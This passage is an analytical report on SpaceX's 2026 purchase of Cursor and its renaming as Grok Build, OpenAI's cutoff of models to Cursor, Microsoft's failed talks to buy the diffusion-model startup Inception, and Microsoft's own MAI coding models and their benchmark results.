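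### The merger review

In June, SpaceX expected to close the purchase in the third quarter, subject to regulatory approval, and it did. American merger filings are confidential, so the date the companies notified the authorities is not public. The companies have not said which authorities outside the United States, if any, reviewed the deal.

The American agencies very likely let the ordinary 30-day waiting period run out without opening an extended inquiry. The deal closed 59 days after it was announced, and a second request for documents would normally have added many months. Neither Advisor Perspectives nor The Next Web mentions an extended inquiry in its report on the closing.

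The agencies can also end the wait early, but they must then publish a notice in the government's official journal, the Federal Register (2026). The FTC did this in June for Musk's purchase of Mesh Optical, a startup that makes parts for data centres, according to The Next Web's *FTC clears Musk to acquire SpaceX alumni startup Mesh* (2026). No such notice appears to exist for Cursor, so the agencies probably took the full 30 days. Bloomberg's sources had expected SpaceX to complete the purchase in July, but nothing suggests that regulators caused the difference in timing.

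The quick clearance shows that a very large company could buy Cursor in the summer of 2026 without a long investigation, despite Cursor's price and importance to developers. SpaceX had no product comparable to Copilot, so its experience fits the account of Reuters' sources, who said people at Microsoft worried about Copilot in particular.

The expiry of SpaceX's waiting period is little evidence of how a Microsoft purchase would have gone. The agencies publish no reasoning when they let a waiting period expire, so Microsoft could not have cited any finding about the market, Cursor's strength or the importance of Claude Code. The agencies also didn't have to decide whether two leading coding assistants could merge. Google needed 12 months to buy Wiz, although the two barely competed. This suggests that a buyer's history with regulators also matters, and Microsoft's was closer to Google's than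 to SpaceX's.

### OpenAI's withdrawal

On 28 August, two weeks after the sale to SpaceX closed, OpenAI, one of Cursor's main suppliers, gave notice that it would stop providing models to Cursor on 12 November. Its contract allowed it to cancel within a limited period after Cursor changed owners. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) said that the company could not trust SpaceX to follow its terms of service. OpenAI accused Twitter of breaking a contract with it after Musk bought Twitter, and noted that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. It also refused to supply Cursor with future models, including Astra, which it released in November.

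OpenAI had a commercial reason too. The research firm IDC's *OpenAI's Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) argues that the decision strengthened Codex and turned access to models into a competitive weapon. Both motives could have played a part, and OpenAI was giving up a customer that it valued at over $1 billion a year. IDC adds that developers could still use supported OpenAI models in Cursor by connecting their own OpenAI accounts, so the cutoff would have been only partial, though inconvenient for many of them.

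OpenAI's models were still available in early December, after the November end date, and nobody had announced a new one, according to AlternativeTo's *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build* (2026). Anthropic and Google also continued to supply models. Both rented computing power from SpaceX, which may have given them a reason to stay on good terms with it, although neither has said so.

A sale to Microsoft would presumably have let OpenAI cancel the contract too, though Microsoft's own licence to OpenAI's models might have made up for the loss.

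### From Cursor to Grok Build

Cursor kept growing at first under SpaceX. It brought in $608 million between the closing and the end of September, according to 凤凰网's *Cursor更名Grok Build* (2026), a Chinese news report that cites SpaceX's financial filing. Over those 48 days, that is a rate of about $4.6 billion a year. Cursor's annualised revenue had been $3 billion in the spring, so it was now doubling roughly every seven or eight months, instead of every three. Growth had clearly slowed, but it was still fast enough to reach the $6 billion that Cursor had forecast for the end of the year. The figure covers only the first weeks after the sale, and it can't show how customers responded to OpenAI's notice because the models were still available.

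On 30 November SpaceX renamed the Cursor app Grok Build. The name also covers SpaceX's own terminal coding tool, which now runs on Cursor's agent harness, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its work. *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (Bonifacic, 2026) credits that harness with making Cursor popular. SpaceX told existing users that their editor, agent sessions and access to other companies' models would stay the same.

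The name Grok Build is a risk because Cursor had sold itself partly on letting developers choose their model. Ehsan (2026), in *The Cursor Name Is Gone. SpaceX Just Renamed It Grok Build*, observes that many had picked Cursor because it seemed neutral between models. A tool named after one company's model doesn't look neutral, even if the menu still lists the others. It is too early to tell whether users will leave over the name. SpaceX evidently hopes to win some users from competitors, since the terminal tool can import a developer's Claude Code settings and continue work begun in Claude Code or Codex.

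SpaceX also rewrote the window in which developers manage their agents. According to 凤凰网, the new version no longer depends on the internal structure of VS Code, responds about three times as fast and can handle dozens or even hundreds of agents at once. A small team expected the rewrite to take months but finished it in weeks with help from Grok Build's own agents. The editor itself remains, but the part of the product that matters most for agents has moved away from Microsoft's software. SpaceX's Grok products also include Origin, a code repository for AI agents, which puts SpaceX in GitHub's original business.

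## What did Microsoft do after walking away?

After deciding not to buy Cursor, Microsoft put its own coding model into GitHub Copilot and kept renting stronger models from other companies. It also discussed buying Inception, a small AI startup, but by November Nvidia was close to buying it. Microsoft doesn't seem to have announced a large AI acquisition between May and early December 2026, though small ones often attract little notice. Copilot lost ground among developers in those months, mostly to Claude Code and Codex. A deal to buy Cursor could hardly have prevented that, because Microsoft would almost certainly still have been waiting for approval.

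### The talks with Inception

Researchers Stefano Ermon of Stanford, Aditya Grover of UCLA and Volodymyr Kuleshov of Cornell founded Inception in 2024. Microsoft already had ties to the company when it considered buying it. Its venture fund, M12, joined a $50 million funding round in late 2025, as did Nvidia, according to The Decoder's *Inception raises $50 million to bring fast, affordable diffusion models*. Microsoft also offered Inception's models to developers through its cloud.

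In May 2026, three people told Reuters that Microsoft and Inception were in talks. Inception had recently hired a bank to negotiate and wanted more than $1 billion. SpaceX, which had just secured Cursor, was also pursuing Inception.

Inception was unusual because its models generate text by diffusion. Nearly all language models are autoregressive, meaning they produce one token at a time, choosing each based on those before it. A diffusion model starts with a rough, noisy version of a passage and refines many tokens at once, as Constantin explains in *Inception's Mercury 3* (2026). Image generators have long used diffusion.

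A diffusion model gains speed by running fewer steps in sequence. As a made-up example, suppose a reply has 1,000 tokens. An autoregressive model has to run 1,000 times, so at 5 milliseconds a run the reply takes 5 seconds. A diffusion model might refine the whole reply in 50 rounds. Each round takes longer, perhaps 20 milliseconds, because it handles far more tokens, but the reply is ready in 1 second. The advantage depends on keeping the number of rounds low. If the model needed 250 rounds to write equally well, it would also take 5 seconds.

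A round that covers 1,000 tokens can take much less than 1,000 times as long as a single token, because a chip producing one token for one user spends most of its time fetching the model's parameters from memory. It can apply the same parameters to many tokens in little extra time. Companies that run autoregressive models get some of the same benefit by serving many users together, so diffusion helps most where one user, or one agent, is waiting for an answer.

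A coding agent that needs 100 such replies in a row would spend more than eight minutes waiting for the autoregressive model in this example, and less than two waiting for the diffusion model. Inception's technology could therefore have made Copilot noticeably faster, although a faster model would not shorten the time an agent spends running tests.

Writing tokens at the same time can make them inconsistent. A program might reasonably call a variable "total" or "sum", but it has to use the same name throughout. An autoregressive model has already written the first name when it reaches the second, while a diffusion model that fills both places in the same round may use a different name in each and then have to correct the mismatch in a later round.

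### Doubts about scaling

AI researchers told Reuters that diffusion could be unpredictable and that it was unclear whether it would work for the very largest models. Part of the reason for doubt is that the usual method, autoregression, scales so well. Sander Dieleman, a researcher at Google DeepMind, explains in *Continuous diffusion language models* (2026) that an autoregressive model performs the same task at every step, predicting a token from the ones before it. During training it is given the real text up to each point, so it can learn from every position in a passage at once. Companies have spent years and enormous sums refining this approach, and a buyer of Inception would have been betting that diffusion, which is less familiar, could catch up.

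Inception released much stronger evidence on 19 October, with a model called Mercury 3. Inception's *Diffusion at Scale* reports that Mercury 3 is more than 40 times the size of the company's first model and just as fast, at 1,068 tokens a second. It outperformed GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, the quick, inexpensive models from OpenAI and Anthropic, while running four to eight times faster.

Mercury 3 shows that diffusion models can improve a great deal as they grow. But *Why Inception's Mercury 3 upends AI economics* (Hiner, 2026) places it level with the low- and mid-tier models of the leading laboratories, and the doubts Reuters reported were about much larger models. Microsoft wanted a leading model by 2027. In May, five months before Mercury 3, it would have had to judge from smaller models whether diffusion could help it meet that goal.

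### How Inception slipped away

Around 20 November, The Information's *Nvidia Nears Acquisition of Diffusion AI Developer for More Than $500 Million* reported that Nvidia was in advanced talks to buy Inception for at least $500 million, citing three people with knowledge of the talks. *英偉達洽談至少5億收購Inception* (2026), in the Chinese-language newspaper 星島日報, adds that Nvidia would also pay performance awards to its new employees, and mentions Microsoft's earlier interest. Nvidia wanted Inception's technology and researchers for Nemotron, its family of open models.

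Inception's three founders were expected to join Nvidia, but the terms weren't final, according to 凤凰网's *消息称英伟达将豪掷逾5亿美元，收购“比ChatGPT更快的AI”公司Inception* (2026). The deal does not appear to have been confirmed since.

Microsoft's own talks evidently ended without a deal between May and November, and neither company has said why. Fear of regulators is a weaker explanation than it was for Cursor, since Inception mainly sold access to models and had no coding assistant to rival Copilot. Price isn't an obvious explanation either. Microsoft could easily have afforded the more than $1 billion that Inception asked for in May, let alone the $500 million that Nvidia was discussing. Microsoft may have doubted the technology, or Inception may have preferred Nvidia, whose chips it already used.

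Microsoft also failed to complete a second purchase that spring or summer, even though this one involved little overlap to worry about. That is a small reason to doubt that regulators alone kept it from buying Cursor. A company still deciding whether to buy or build may talk to several startups and buy none of them.

### Microsoft's own coding models

Microsoft had also been building its own models, and on 2 June it released seven from its Superintelligence Team at Build, its developer conference. Two of them matter most for coding.

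| | MAI-Thinking-1 | MAI-Code-1-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | General reasoning, including code | Fast, cheap coding inside Copilot |
| Parameters active at a time | 35 billion | About 5 billion |
| Score on SWE-Bench Pro | 53% | 51% |
| Availability in June | Private preview | Gradual release to Copilot users in VS Code |

On SWE-Bench Pro, which tests whether a model can fix problems in real software projects, the smaller model came within two points of the larger one with a seventh of the active parameters. Microsoft AI's *Microsoft Build 2026* (2026) gives the smaller model's size simply as 5 billion parameters, while VibeCodeHQ (2026), a blog on coding tools, puts the total at 137 billion. Both are probably right, because the blog describes a "mixture of experts", a design in which only a small part of the model works on each token, and Microsoft's figure seems to count only that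 part.

The number of active parameters largely determines how much computing each token takes. Cursor's Composer 2 has 32 billion active parameters, so MAI-Code-1-Flash needs about a sixth as much computing per token. The published results don't show which model writes better code, because Cursor and Microsoft chose different tests. VibeCodeHQ compares Microsoft's model with Claude Haiku 4.5, which scored 35 percent on SWE-Bench Pro. Haiku is the smallest of Anthropic's models, and developers generally give their hardest tasks to larger ones.

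MAI-Thinking-1 was closer to Microsoft's aim of matching the leading laboratories. Microsoft (2026) reports that it equalled Claude Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench Pro, and that raters who didn't know which model wrote each answer preferred it to Claude Sonnet 4.6. But Anthropic had released Opus 4.6 in February, as Thurrott's *Build 2026* (2026) notes, so Microsoft was about four months behind on this test. That is a good result for the team's first reasoning model, but short of the target Suleyman had set for 2027.

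Microsoft trained both models without distillation, the practice of training a model on the output of a stronger one. Distilling OpenAI's models would have been cheaper, but the resulting model's abilities would have come from the partner Microsoft was trying to rely on less. Cursor had built Composer 2 from Kimi, an existing model. By June Microsoft had made a coding model from scratch, which Cursor had not yet shown it could do.

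Microsoft also trained MAI-Code-1-Flash inside the software that Copilot uses to give a model its tools, so that the training conditions matched those of actual use. Cursor had trained Composer in a similar way, and that method was one of the better reasons for wanting to buy the company. MAI-Code-1-Flash was ready on 2 June, so work on it must have been well under way in March and April. The people weighing the purchase may have known that Microsoft would soon have part of what Cursor offered, which would have made the purchase easier to give up. However, no source connects the decision to train the model with the decision not to buy Cursor.

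Microsoft AI's *MAI Code 1 Flash Model Card* limits commercial use of the new model to Copilot and the programs that support it, beginning with VS Code, and says a release for Copilot's command-line tool will follow. By Nadella's account, Claude Code had caught Microsoft off guard on the command line. Cursor's editor and autocomplete would not have directly solved that problem.

In October Microsoft let developers run a successor on their own computers. Microsoft AI's *MAI Code 1.1 Flash* (2026) describes a version that stores each parameter in 3 bits, where 16 is common. If the successor also has about 137 billion parameters, this shrinks it from about 274 gigabytes to about 51. Copilot can send suitable tasks to the local model, which is free to use, and harder ones to the cloud models. However, few developers have a computer with the more than 120 gigabytes of memory that Microsoft recommends.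 The local version is still an experiment, but it could eventually lower Copilot's running costs.

### Continued dependence on other laboratories

These models could replace other companies' models for routine work, but Microsoft still needed outside suppliers for the most demanding tasks. It still offered Anthropic's and Google's models in Copilot alongside OpenAI's, and its payments to Anthropic were growing. Relying on several suppliers while it developed its own models required no acquisition, and may be a comfortable position for a customer with Microsoft's bargaining power.

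Ali Farhadi, who was leading the Superintelligence Team by August, described self-sufficiency as a long-term mission in an interview for Foley's *Microsoft 2.5* (2026). The team was also hiring researchers who had worked at the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit laboratory in Seattle. These hires gave Microsoft some of the talent that Reuters' sources had named as a reason for buying startups, but not the customers or popular product that Cursor would have brought.

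### Did passing on Cursor cost Microsoft anything?

Copilot and Cursor both lost share among developers between JetBrains' two surveys, while Claude Code and Codex gained. Most developers who left Copilot can't have switched to Cursor, or Cursor's share would have grown. If Microsoft had bought Cursor, it would have owned two tools that were losing share to the same competitors.

Timing makes the surveys even less useful for judging the decision. If Microsoft had agreed to buy Cursor in April 2026, a review as long as the one for Google's purchase of Wiz would have lasted until April 2027, and one as long as the Activision review until early 2028. The two companies would have had to stay separate until then, so Copilot's 2026 results would have looked much the same whether or not the purchase was a good idea. Nadella's subscriber total doesn't help either, because it predates the episode,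 and a newer total would have the same weakness as the surveys.

Cursor's own growth is better evidence that Microsoft gave up something valuable. A price of $50 billion would have been 25 times Cursor's annualised revenue when Microsoft was deciding in the spring, but only about 11 times in the weeks after SpaceX took over.

But Cursor achieved that growth with SpaceX's chips and a model the two companies had trained together. Microsoft might have supplied as much computing power or much less, and many of Cursor's staff might have left during a long review. Cursor's sales under SpaceX also don't show whether its thin margins had improved, so Microsoft could have overpaid even if the business had grown.

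Microsoft's clearest loss from not buying Cursor was defensive. A signed agreement would have immediately kept Cursor away from other buyers, even while regulators examined the deal. Instead, Cursor now belongs to SpaceX, which has started its own code repository. If developers begin to store their projects there, Microsoft will have lost more than some Copilot subscriptions. It is too early to know whether they will, and Microsoft might have faced a similar challenge from Anthropic or OpenAI anyway.
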